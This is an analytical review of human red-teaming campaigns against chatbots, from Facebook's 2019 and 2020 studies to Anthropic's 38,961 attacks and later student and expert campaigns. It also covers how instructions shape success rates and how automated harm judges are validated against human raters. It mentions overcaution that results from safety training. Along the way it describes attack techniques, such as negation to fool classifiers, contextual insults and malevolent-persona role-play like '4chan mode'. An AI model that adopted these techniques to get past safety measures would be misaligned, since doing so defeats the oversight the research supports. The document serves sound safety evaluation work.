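In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) wanted a classifier that could recognise offensive messages even when the sender was trying to disguise them. They first trained one on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers then wrote messages they considered offensive, hoping the classifier would mark them as safe. "Offensive" meant unsuitable for a friendly conversation with someone the writer had just met online.

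A worker could earn up to five points in a session and had two tries at each point. The points had no cash value, though the team paid bonuses for good effort. To keep the messages varied, the interface suggested a topic half the time, such as bowling or Gouda cheese. Once the team had 1,000 offensive messages that the classifier had missed, it retrained the classifier on them and started another round. From then on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one.

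After three rounds, the team changed the task. Workers now saw part of a conversation between two people and had to write an offensive next message.

| Round | Average score out of 5 | Share of messages that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 31.1% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 18.3% |
| With a conversation | 2.89 | 76.8% |

Retraining made the classifier much harder to fool. The two columns count different things because a worker had two tries to win each point. In the third round, for example, a success rate of 18.3% per message gives about a one in three chance of winning each point, or 1.7 points out of five, which is close to the actual average. The same calculation for the last row gives about 4.7 points instead of 2.89, so the two figures in that row probably don't describe the same set of attempts. By either figure, the workers did better than in the third round.

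A conversation helps workers fool the classifier because a message can be harmless alone but hurtful in context. In one example, a person says that they cook occasionally but prefer to read, and the worker replies that reading the menu doesn't count. The classifier was trained only on single messages, so it was unlikely to recognise this as an insult.

The team also asked workers for 3,000 offensive messages without giving them a classifier to beat. Workers who did have to beat the classifier adapted to its weaknesses. About 18% of the non-adversarial messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. The word "not" was more common in the adversarial messages, because negation confused the classifier. In a blind comparison of 100 messages of each kind, annotators found that more of the adversarial ones used figurative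 language (19% against 11%) and required knowledge of the world (14% against 8%). Bullying was less common in the adversarial messages (28% against 60%), while attacks on protected groups were more common (25% against 16%).

The new messages were useful for training. A classifier trained on all three rounds had an F1 score of 67.6 on adversarial messages held back for testing, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of offensive messages that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. But adversarial training also caused more false alarms. On Wikipedia comments, the share of correct alarms fell from 85% to 71%.

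The original classifier scored 0 on the adversarial messages only because the team had kept just the ones it missed. A test set collected this way is always hardest for the system that the workers were trying to beat, so it isn't a fair way to compare that system with one they never attacked.

### Goading a chatbot

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) asked workers to make a chatbot write offensive text, whereas workers in the 2019 study wrote it themselves. The worker spoke first, and the conversation ran for 14 messages in total. After every reply, the worker estimated how many people would find it unsafe: almost nobody, fewer than 10%, fewer than half, or more than half. Three other workers later checked the labels.

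The team collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive. Workers wrote about two-thirds of those, and the chatbots they were testing wrote the rest.

The campaign's success rate is much higher when measured by conversation than by reply. The chatbot said something offensive at least once in 4,581 conversations (79%), but only about a quarter of all chatbot replies were offensive.

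Many workers began by swearing at the chatbots, which gave offensive replies to about a third of offensive messages but to only 12.9% of safe ones. Existing filters could catch most profane messages, so the team learned little from them. It therefore rewrote the instructions to recommend open questions about sensitive topics instead of obvious profanity.

The team measured the effect with a statistical model that accounted for the chatbot and the worker's experience. The table shows the model's results converted into changes in the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not).

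| Outcome | Change in the odds with the new instructions |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's reply was unsafe, according to other workers | up 21% |
| The chatbot's reply was unsafe, according to the attacker | up 101% |
| The worker's own message was unsafe | down 30% |

Under the new instructions, workers wrote fewer offensive messages but drew more offensive replies, as intended. The improvement was far larger by the attackers' own labels than by the other workers' labels. The new wording may have made attackers label replies more strictly as well as attack more skilfully, and a team that relied on the attackers' labels would have overestimated the benefit. Because the two sets of instructions were used one after the other, unrelated changes over time may also have contributed.

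Workers improved with practice. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 4% with each task a worker completed and by about 15% with each additional message in a conversation. Xu and colleagues think that workers gradually discovered the weaknesses of the chatbot they were talking to. That is plausible, but chatbots of the time tended to copy what users wrote, so a conversation full of insults could have made later replies worse even if the worker had learned nothing. The improvement between tasks is better evidence of learning because every task started a new conversation.

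Workers who went on to do more tasks had also drawn more unsafe replies in their first task than workers who left after one. The team welcomed this because skilled attackers would supply more of the data.

During the campaign, the share of offensive replies ranged from about 10% for a chatbot with a safety filter to nearly 90% for one designed to be hostile. Xu and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare chatbots, since the workers' skill and experience changed over time. For a fairer comparison, they had every chatbot reply to the openings of the same 180 conversations from the campaign. Three people judged each reply. The team's main chatbot gave an acceptable reply 55% of the time. Adding a filter trained on the campaign's attacks raised this to 94.4%.

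A fixed test makes the comparison fair, but its attacks can't adapt to a new defence. The 94.4% therefore probably overstates how well the new filter would do against people who could study it and change their approach. In the 2019 study, workers in the third round still got 18.3% of their messages past a classifier trained on attacks from the two earlier rounds.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Ganguli and colleagues gave their 324 workers more freedom. They asked workers to make an AI assistant "behave badly", listed a few sample topics, and told them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. The team left each worker to decide what counted as harm. Workers talked to randomly chosen models without knowing which ones they were. The suggested length was four turns, and most conversations lasted between one and four.

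Workers picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn, which made each attack more likely to succeed. If a model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, at least one of two independent replies will be harmful 19% of the time. The campaign's success rate is therefore not comparable with that of a campaign that shows one reply per turn.

Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks across twelve models. Nearly half of the attacks targeted a single model because the team needed extra training data from it. A different mix of models would have given a different success rate.

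The twelve models were of four types, each in three sizes. The first type was a plain language model, and the second had a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third generated 16 replies and showed the worker the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewarded replies to which the same scoring model gave good scores.

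The two measures of success gave different results for these last models. By the scoring model's ratings, they became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The team had trained these models to do well on the scoring model, so its ratings are not independent evidence, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that good scores were to be expected. The workers' ratings avoid this circularity but are noisy, as the low agreement between workers and reviewers shows.

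About 50 people wrote some 80% of the attacks, more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were also better than others at getting harmful replies. The team compared the models again, adjusting statistically for each worker's skill, and the main results held.

That adjustment keeps the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't make the attacks more varied. If 50 people write most of them, the campaign covers mainly what those 50 people thought of. The 2020 study suggests that the workers who stay are often more skilled. At Anthropic, though, the fixed price also rewarded people who reused a template, so a worker with 600 attacks may have been skilled, quick or both.

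### What the workers tried and what they missed

Reviewers tagged each of 1,000 attack transcripts with up to two topics. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Of these, attacks involving non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Across the whole dataset, requests for advice on committing violence seemed to work better than attempts to elicit offensive language.

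The team also found types of attack that it had not expected. One small group of attacks subtly tried to elicit misinformation, and another concerned cruelty to animals. A group of 916 attacks asked for private information, such as addresses. The models invented some of the addresses they supplied, so an apparent leak wasn't always real. Reviewers often used the tag "Other", which suggests that a campaign organised around a fixed list of harms would have missed some of what these workers found.

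But the workers' attacks also had large gaps. The models were trained partly on Python code, yet the team found no attacks that asked for harmful programs. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff also found a kind of attack that worked but was missing from the workers' data. They asked the model to play a malevolent character, for instance by entering "4chan mode", named after a web forum known for offensive posts.

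These gaps may exist because the staff knew more about language models than most crowd workers did, or because the workers' instructions were about offensive conversation and didn't mention code. Ganguli and colleagues consider both explanations for the missing code attacks. They could have told the workers that such attacks were allowed, but they prescribed little because they wanted creative ideas.

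The campaign's size is therefore a poor guide to its coverage. The 38,961 attempts were neither independent nor spread evenly over everything a model can do. If they had been both, finding no failures of a certain kind would have been strong evidence that such failures were rare. Nobody tried to get harmful code, so the absence of failures of that kind is no evidence of how safe the models were at programming.

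### An audit of the harmlessness data

Anthropic also published a dataset for training models to be helpful and harmless. For the harmless part, crowd workers tried to provoke a model and then chose between two replies, much as in the campaign above. Developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models by the time *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited it. The audit covers these pairs of replies, not the separate file of 38,961 rated attacks.

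The auditors used an algorithm to sort the workers' prompts into ten topics. Nine were recognisable kinds of attack, such as theft, drugs, violence and racist language. The auditors called the tenth "irrelevant" because it included prompts that were not adversarial. One worker asked whether time flows only forward, and another asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no labels for how serious a prompt is, so harmless questions like these count as much as prompts about violent crime.

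Ordinary questions submitted as attacks would also lower the measured attack success rate. Each sensible answer would count as a failed attack, making the model look safer than it is.

The auditors then read 4,200 of the 42,000 replies that workers had chosen as the less harmful of a pair and sorted them into three groups.

| Preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
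| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question, or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful: answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

The workers had not necessarily chosen badly, because they could only pick from the model's replies. Often both replies were harmful, so the "harmless" one was only the less harmful of the two. This is a serious flaw in training data, because a model may learn to imitate nonsense or mild harm. Chehbouni and colleagues also found that training on the dataset could make models overcautious, more so for some demographic groups than for others. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of the data than in the helpful part.

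For someone studying attacks, the 43.7% is the share of attacks that worked twice, since even the better of the two replies was harmful. This is higher than the 35% success rate that workers reported in the larger campaign, but the two figures are not comparable because the data differ and the auditors did the labelling themselves.

### How instructions change the results

The missing code attacks and Facebook's revised instructions both suggest that the wording of instructions matters. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined each category of harm, while others never explained what counted as harmful. Two teams testing the same system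 for the same harm could therefore give their attackers almost entirely different directions.

The second part of the study was a simulation that used language models instead of people as attackers. The team took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human attackers, including those from the Facebook and Anthropic campaigns. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added a request for instructions to make a particular poison.

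An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and revised them with an algorithm that responds to the target's replies. With five target models, this came to 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. An automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they did not. Definitions of harm had the opposite association, with 15.1% success when the instructions included them and 18.7% when they did not. Feffer and colleagues point out that both of these contrasts are observational. The team did not add or remove examples and definitions but compared instructions that already had them with instructions that didn't. There were only five originals:

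| Source of the original instructions | Worked examples | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Facebook (now Meta) | No | Yes |
| KAIST, a Korean university | No | No |
| Gray Swan, an AI security company | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes |

Each contrast therefore compares two original sets of instructions with three. The UK institute's instructions have both features, so the group with examples differs from the group with definitions only in containing Anthropic's instructions instead of Facebook's. If each original set accounted for about the same number of usable attacks, the gap between 21.7% and 15.1% means that attacks written under Anthropic's instructions succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those written under Facebook's. That could be due to the examples, the definitions or something else, such as Facebook's ban on clearly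 offensive wording or its 30-word limit on messages.

It is also unclear whether people would show the same patterns. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger a safety refusal in the attacking model, which is less likely to be a problem with a crowd worker. Examples gave the model a pattern to imitate, but a person who imitates them might try fewer ideas of their own. The 2020 comparison of instructions, despite its weaknesses, is more direct evidence about human attackers.

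The team did assign the kind of harm and the level of detail, so these results are experimental. Detail made little difference overall, with success rates of 18.3% for the broadest instructions, 16.1% for the middle level and 17.3% for the most specific. The kind of harm mattered more, as success averaged about 13% for physical harm and 20% for psychological harm. The team estimated that a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. These factors are rough because the study had only three kinds of harm and five main targets, but the main patterns also appeared when the team used a stronger, proprietary model as the attacker or as the target.

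A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the instructions given to the attackers. A low rate may mean that the system is safe, or that the instructions directed the attackers towards the harms it handles best.

### Paid and student campaigns since 2025

Crowdwork platforms seem to have become a less common source of attackers. Feffer and colleagues classify only two of the manual exercises they reviewed as using crowd workers, Anthropic's campaign and one from 2024. Their classification leaves out Facebook's campaign, so it may leave out others too. Recent organisers have more often recruited people with particular knowledge or offered prizes in open competitions.

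As in the older design, the KAIST campaign of 2026 paid members of the public for a short session, in this case $38. But the organisers looked for people with personal experience of one kind of prejudice, stereotypes about *jibangdae* (South Korean universities outside the capital region). The participants tried to draw out these stereotypes in conversations with a chatbot and judged how harmful its replies were. If they got stuck, they could consult cards describing attack strategies.

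A participant who has lived with a stereotype may notice a subtle version of it that a typical crowd worker would miss, but this design provides no evidence about other harms. The cards also reduce participants' need to discover techniques themselves. One card suggested role-playing with a devil persona, which resembles the attack that Anthropic's staff found but its crowd workers did not.

In another recent campaign, described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 48 master's students on an AI course at Sapienza University of Rome had two hours to attack Minerva, a language model trained on Italian and English text. The organisers set nine tasks, such as getting harmful information from the model and making it state falsehoods. The students held 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with an average of about three attacking messages per conversation. The researchers then labelled every conversation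 by hand with the technique or combination of techniques it contained.

Set tasks and technique labels make it easier to notice if no student has used a known technique or if everyone has avoided one of the tasks. Anthropic's team had to look for such gaps after the campaign, by grouping attacks and comparing them with what its own staff had found. However, students on an AI course probably know more about language models than most crowd workers, so the results don't show how well the same design would work on a crowdwork platform.

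*Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a later analysis of the same campaign, explains that the students could also use prompts that an algorithm had produced for other models. Some of the attacks in this nominally human campaign may therefore have been partly written by software.

The later analysis kept only 597 of the 1,364 conversations, in part because many were not independent. Students often returned to the same opening and changed the attack slightly, since the model could answer differently each time. This repetition is more useful than the templates at Anthropic because it can reveal a weakness that appears only occasionally. However, if one opening leads to ten successful variations, a success rate per conversation includes all ten, although the student may have found only one weakness.

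*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) relies less on human creativity. People wrote opening messages in seven safety categories, and software continued the conversations over several turns. The researchers left known jailbreak templates out of the instructions because they wanted people's own ideas for attacks.

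## Agreement among small panels, and between people and automated judges

In many studies of human-written or automated attacks, two or three people judge each conversation to decide whether the attack worked. Increasingly, a language model that those people have checked makes this judgment.

### Three reviewers for each transcript

Ganguli and colleagues hired Upwork freelancers to review 1,000 transcripts from Anthropic's campaign. Three freelancers rated each transcript on the attackers' 0-to-4 scale. Half of the transcripts came from attacks on a prompted model and half from attacks on a model trained with human feedback.

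| Raters | Ratings | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| The attacker and three reviewers | Success or failure | 0.49 |
| The three reviewers | Success or failure | 0.55 |

Reducing the ratings to success (3 or 4) or failure removes disagreements within each category, such as between a 0 and a 2. A 2 and a 3 still count as a disagreement, although the two raters may differ only slightly in strictness.

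The attacker is the only one of the four raters with a stake in the result, and belongs to three of the six possible pairs. Kappa was 0.49 across all six pairs and 0.55 across the three pairs of reviewers. If the proportion of "success" ratings stays about the same when the attacker is left out, these figures imply a kappa of about 0.43 between an attacker and a reviewer. Attackers and reviewers therefore disagreed more than the small rise in the table suggests.

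Even 0.55 leaves a lot of doubt about individual attacks. If two reviewers each called 35% of attacks successful, as the attackers did across the whole campaign, they would give the same verdict about 80% of the time. When one called an attack successful, the other would agree only about 71% of the time.

The reviewers' working conditions may also have affected the result. To support people who were reading upsetting material, Anthropic gave them a shared Slack channel where they could ask questions and swap examples. If they discussed particular transcripts there, reviewers who had the same instructions but no contact with each other would probably agree less. Reviewers could also preview harmful text and skip the conversation, so the ratings of the worst transcripts came from people who were willing to read them.

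### A managed workforce

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger and more closely supervised team of about 70 full-time workers from AIJet, a data-labelling company. The language model Alpaca-7B answered opening questions from Anthropic's attacks and a second collection, and the workers labelled each answer as safe or unsafe in light of the question. They produced 333,963 labels for 99,734 question-and-answer pairs, or just over three per pair.

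AIJet's inspectors checked every batch, and the researchers then checked at least 10% of it, accepting the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. They rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. These figures measure how often the researchers agreed with the workers, not how often the workers agreed with one another.

At first, workers judged an answer's safety and ranked it against other answers in a single step. Workers and researchers disagreed about whether a false answer was harmful, and about how a chatbot should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers then split the task in two. Workers first checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm, marking it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them, and ranked the answers afterwards. Ji and colleagues attribute a rise of about 15% in agreement to this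 change. However, workers were also gaining practice and sending questions to the researchers almost daily, which may explain part of the rise.

Workers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels. If that figure is an average over pairs of workers, it corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.63, since about 55% of the labels were "unsafe". They agreed much less when ranking two answers, on 62.39% of comparisons for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, where coin flips would give 50%. Agreement on harmlessness was this low even though workers had to rank any safe answer above an unsafe one, which decided some comparisons in advance. Judging which of two bad answers is worse seems harder than judging whether an answer is bad.

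### Seventeen raters, and two

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), a study from the data company Appen, collected far more ratings of each reply, about 16. Experienced testers wrote 726 attacks, half text-only and half combining text with an image, and sent each to four models. Seventeen trained annotators gave 47,408 ratings of the 2,904 replies, on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). They didn't know which model had written a reply, and none rated replies to their own attacks.

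Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 overall, but it varied considerably by model.

| Model | Attack success rate, by reply | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0.82 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 0.79 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 0.69 |

Pooling the models helps explain the high overall figure. Ratings vary widely in a pool that contains both Claude's refusals and Pixtral's harmful answers, so the disagreement expected by chance is large and the raters' actual disagreement is small by comparison. Ratings of a single model's replies usually vary less, so the same small disagreements lower alpha more.

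Van Doren and Ford attribute Claude's low alpha to its frequent refusals. In over half of the disagreements about Claude, some annotators saw a flat refusal and others saw a harmless reply. This explains the low alpha only if the calculation treated refusal as a separate level, because both count as 1 on the five-point scale. Claude's narrow range of ratings probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o was also fairly safe and had the highest alpha.

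In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Only two native speakers per language judged a sample of 720 replies. For each reply, they marked whether the model had refused, whether the content was harmful or helpful, and whether the model had understood the request.

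The evaluators agreed on all 2,160 refusal labels, but both had started from the same suggested answers. Software flagged likely refusals by searching for phrases such as "cannot assist", and the evaluators then confirmed them. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well two people would identify refusals unaided. The evaluators disagreed about harm on 84 replies (3.9%) and about helpfulness on 137 (6.3%). Cohen's kappa, calculated separately for each model and language, ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 for harm and from 0.64 to 0.98 for helpfulness.

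The kappa of 0.66 for harm in Qwen3 32B's Yoruba replies may come from a single disputed reply. The sample contained about 120 replies, of which only about 1% were harmful. If one evaluator marked two replies as harmful and the other marked only one of those two, they would have agreed on 119 of 120, giving a kappa of 0.66.

Of the three languages, Yoruba had the fewest disagreements about harm, partly because most of the models understood it so badly. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the question instead of answering it. Two readers can easily agree that this is harmless, but that doesn't show they would agree about a fluent reply containing a subtle ethnic stereotype.

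### Why the four studies do not form a ranking

| Study | Raters | Labels for harm or success | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Three freelancers per conversation, plus the attacker | 4,000 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.32 to 0.55 |
| Ji and colleagues | About three full-time workers per answer | 333,963 | Raw agreement | 81.68% |
| Van Doren and Ford | Up to 17 trained annotators per reply | 47,408 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 |
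| Anyanwu and colleagues | Two native speakers per reply | 4,320 | Cohen's kappa | 0.66 to 0.98 |

The gap between 0.32 and 0.80, both from five-point scales, may partly reflect differences in the statistics and the material judged, not just the quality of the raters. Alpha can count near misses as partial agreement, while Fleiss' kappa counts them as disagreement. The Upwork reviewers judged whole conversations, in which a model might refuse twice and then comply, whereas Appen's annotators judged single replies. Those replies came from models that differed greatly in safety, which raises alpha.

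By the estimates above, the reviewers and the BeaverTails workers both had raw agreement of about 80%, and their kappas were about 0.55 and 0.63. The reported figures, 0.55 and 81.68%, look further apart because the first is a kappa and the second is raw agreement.

The number of raters doesn't explain the differences either. Adding raters gives a steadier estimate of how much people agree, but it doesn't make any two of them agree more often.

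Correcting for chance can reverse whether judges appear to agree more or less about safer models. Ji and colleagues compared verdicts from people, GPT-4 and their own classifier on answers from four models, and found less raw disagreement about the safer models. At Appen, the safest model had the lowest alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. The two results can be consistent because chance agreement is high when nearly every reply is safe.

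### Accuracy or conformity

Training can make annotators more accurate, or it can make them better at predicting what the researchers want. Agreement rises in both cases.

The rise in BeaverTails is mainly evidence of conformity, since the researchers' own labels were the standard. Selection also favored conformity, because candidates had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. The team of 70 came from a pool of about 200, and someone who understood the task but had a different view of harm would have struggled to get in. Ji and colleagues did not demand 100% agreement, partly because doing so might add more of their own biases to the data.

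For some labels, accuracy means following the guideline. Under the BeaverTails guideline, for example, a strong opinion on current politics counts as unsafe. Developers can choose whether to adopt that policy, but once they do, workers who learn it label more accurately by its terms.

Other labels depend on facts, and the guideline can be wrong about them. In one of its examples, a user asks whether it is safe to eat 4,000 milligrams of salt, and the chatbot says yes, provided the user controls other sources. The guideline calls this an error of scientific common sense and marks it unsafe. But the World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than 5 grams of salt a day, so 4 grams is within the limit. The researchers may have been thinking of sodium. A team well trained on the guideline would agree almost perfectly on this label, even though it is wrong.

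A guideline can also avoid the need for expertise by changing the question. Labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, decided whether a model had tried to comply with a harmful request and could ignore whether its instructions would work. Malicious code could count as harmful even if it didn't run. Laypeople can apply this rule without knowing chemistry or programming, which avoids the problem Anthropic had with bomb-making requests. But the resulting success rate includes attacks that gave the attacker nothing useful.

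Researchers can distinguish accuracy from conformity only if some items have correct answers that are known independently of the guideline. The library could have one group of annotators study its labelling rules and another read the last chapters of the novels. If the first group agreed more after training but still mistook invented endings for real ones, the training would have taught them only to conform. None of the four studies compared its labels with such an outside standard, so their figures are evidence only of consistency.

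### Checking an automated judge against people

Developers usually validate an automated judge on a sample of replies. Several people label each reply without seeing the judge's verdict, and the developers treat the majority label as the reference. They then count the judge's false positives, which are harmless replies that it labels successful attacks, and its false negatives, which are harmful replies that it labels safe.

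Similar totals do not show that two judges agree on individual replies, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people marked 164 of 300 replies as safe and GPT-4o marked 150, which the study describes as closely consistent. With these totals, the two could have disagreed on as few as 14 replies or as many as 286.

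Item-by-item comparison has a different limit, which is the quality of the reference. Let a be the judge's accuracy and r the accuracy of the human labels. For yes-or-no labels, if the two make mistakes independently:

agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

If the human labels are right 90% of the time, a perfect judge agrees with them 90% of the time, and a judge that is itself 90% accurate agrees with them 82% of the time. A judge that makes every mistake the people made, and no others, would score 100%. The comparison therefore can't show that a judge is more accurate than the human labels, even when it is. A score above 90% would suggest that the judge and the people shared some mistakes.

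Researchers often report how well people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge agreed with six annotators at a kappa of 0.71, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. Each annotator labelled only 30 responses, so the gap is too small to show that people agree better with each other than with the judge.

*Chain of Risk* (2026) had three people and two language-model judges score 80 samples of models' reasoning and final answers. For final answers, severity scores had an average correlation of 0.82 between a judge and a person, and 0.78 between two people. A judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other without understanding harm better than they do. Each person has some quirks that the others don't share, so a judge whose scores stay close to the average will correlate well with everyone. If all three people overlook the same danger,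 such a judge will overlook it too.

Sharing instructions can also raise agreement. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tests attacks in Indian languages, gave two native speakers the same safety policy and scoring guidelines as its judge. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, agreement between people and the judge was 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. On the scale from 1 to 5, agreement for Hindi was only 0.70. As at Anthropic, merging the levels into two labels removed disagreements about severity. These results show that the judge can apply the policy roughly as these speakers do, but they don't test whether the policy itself is sound.

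In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.97. If an automated judge differs substantially from a group this consistent, noise in the human ratings is unlikely to be the reason. The judge could still be right, but only if the nine people made the same mistake.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

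None of these figures answers the practical question of whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that gives a yes or no. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate how well the judge matches the remaining annotators, and how well the person left out matches them.
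2. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as that person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because people cost more. The recommended allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share.
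5. Repeat this for every annotator, correct for having run several tests, and count how many people the judge beat. The judge passes if it beat at least half.

Suppose the library wants to replace its annotators, Ada, Ben and Cleo, with an automated judge, and all three have labelled the same 100 conversations as "revealed" or "kept". With three annotators and two labels, the judge does worse than Ada on a conversation only if it disagrees with all three people, and better only if she disagrees with Ben, Cleo and the judge. Otherwise they tie.

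In this example, the judge contradicts all three people on 6 conversations. Ada stands alone on 10, Ben on 6 and Cleo on none.

| Person left out | Judge did better | Person did better | Judge at least as good | Person at least as good | p-value with an allowance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 6 | 94% | 90% | 0.0004 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 94% | 94% | 0.0025 |
| Cleo | 0 | 6 | 94% | 100% | 0.048 |

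For Ada, the person's share minus the judge's is 0.90 − 0.94 = −0.04. The standard deviation of the differences on single conversations is 0.4, so:

t = (−0.04 − 0.1) / (0.4 / √100) = −3.5

A value this far below zero would be very unlikely if the judge were worse than Ada by the full allowance or more. Cleo's p-value is below the usual cut-off of 0.05 but above 0.027, the cut-off for the largest p-value after correcting for three tests. The judge therefore beats Ada and Ben but not Cleo, and it passes because two out of three is more than half.

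Without the allowance, this judge would beat nobody, but with the one used for experts it would beat all three. The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more, so a judge can fall further short of an expert and still replace one. That may be acceptable for rating poetry. When the expert is checking for usable weapons instructions, the harm from missing a danger should count as well as the expert's cost.

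The test is also limited by its annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", the best possible judge by their measure always gives the annotators' majority label. So if all three annotators mistook an invented ending to one of the library's novels for the real one, a judge that labelled the ending correctly would lose to them on that item. The team also warns that weak annotators are easier to beat, and asks researchers to report how well the annotators agree. If agreement is low, they recommend an allowance below 0.1 and more items.

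The test covered ten datasets, none of which consisted of attacks on chatbots. On nine of them, at least one of six language models passed with some form of prompting. But results varied within a dataset. Most models could replace experts in rating summaries for coherence and relevance, but not for fluency and consistency. A judge that passes on one question may therefore fail on another, so one that recognises insults well may still need a separate test on medical advice.

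The test has to follow each annotator across many items, which is awkward on a crowdwork platform where people label a few replies and leave. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that works without a record of who gave which label. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and at least three human labels for each, swaps one of the labels for the judge's, and checks whether agreement falls. With panels of three, the default setting allows disagreement, measured as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, to grow by up to 10%. If the human panel started at the Upwork reviewers' agreement of 0.55, disagreement could rise from 0.45 to 0.495, so the mixed panel's agreement would have to be reliably above about 0.505.

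Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Using the best of five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 95 (47%), although choosing the method after seeing the results inflates the pass rate. The researchers recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgment for a model to preserve.

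### Errors on attacked chatbots

A judge that does well on ordinary replies may do badly on replies to attacks. Attacks can produce garbled or oddly worded text, and each target model has its own style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested whether judges remain accurate under these conditions. The researchers ran five kinds of automated attack on four models, using 100 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, and compared four specialised judges' verdicts with human labels for 6,642 replies.

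The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people through the platform Labelbox to label the other 4,272. The hired labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a reply was harmful.

The human labels show how badly a judge can overcount harmful replies. To save money, the researchers had people label only the replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already rated harmful. People agreed on 1,437 of these 6,642 replies, or 22%, and the other 5,205 were false positives. The paper's text gives the 1,437 as 78%, which doesn't match these counts.

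The researchers then selected 2,746 replies, half of which people had judged harmful and half harmless, and ran the four judges on them. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance, much worse than earlier validations had suggested. This result doesn't estimate their accuracy in everyday use, because StrongREJECT had already rated every reply in the set harmful. The set therefore left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, as well as any harmful replies that StrongREJECT had rated safe. All four judges date from 2024, and newer general-purpose models may do better.

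*MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, compared two judges with human labels on replies from five target models. The GPT-based judge had far fewer false positives but agreed less with the human labels, especially for DeepSeek and Qwen3. It must therefore have missed more of the harmful replies. A developer who looked only at false positives would choose this judge and overlook more successful attacks.

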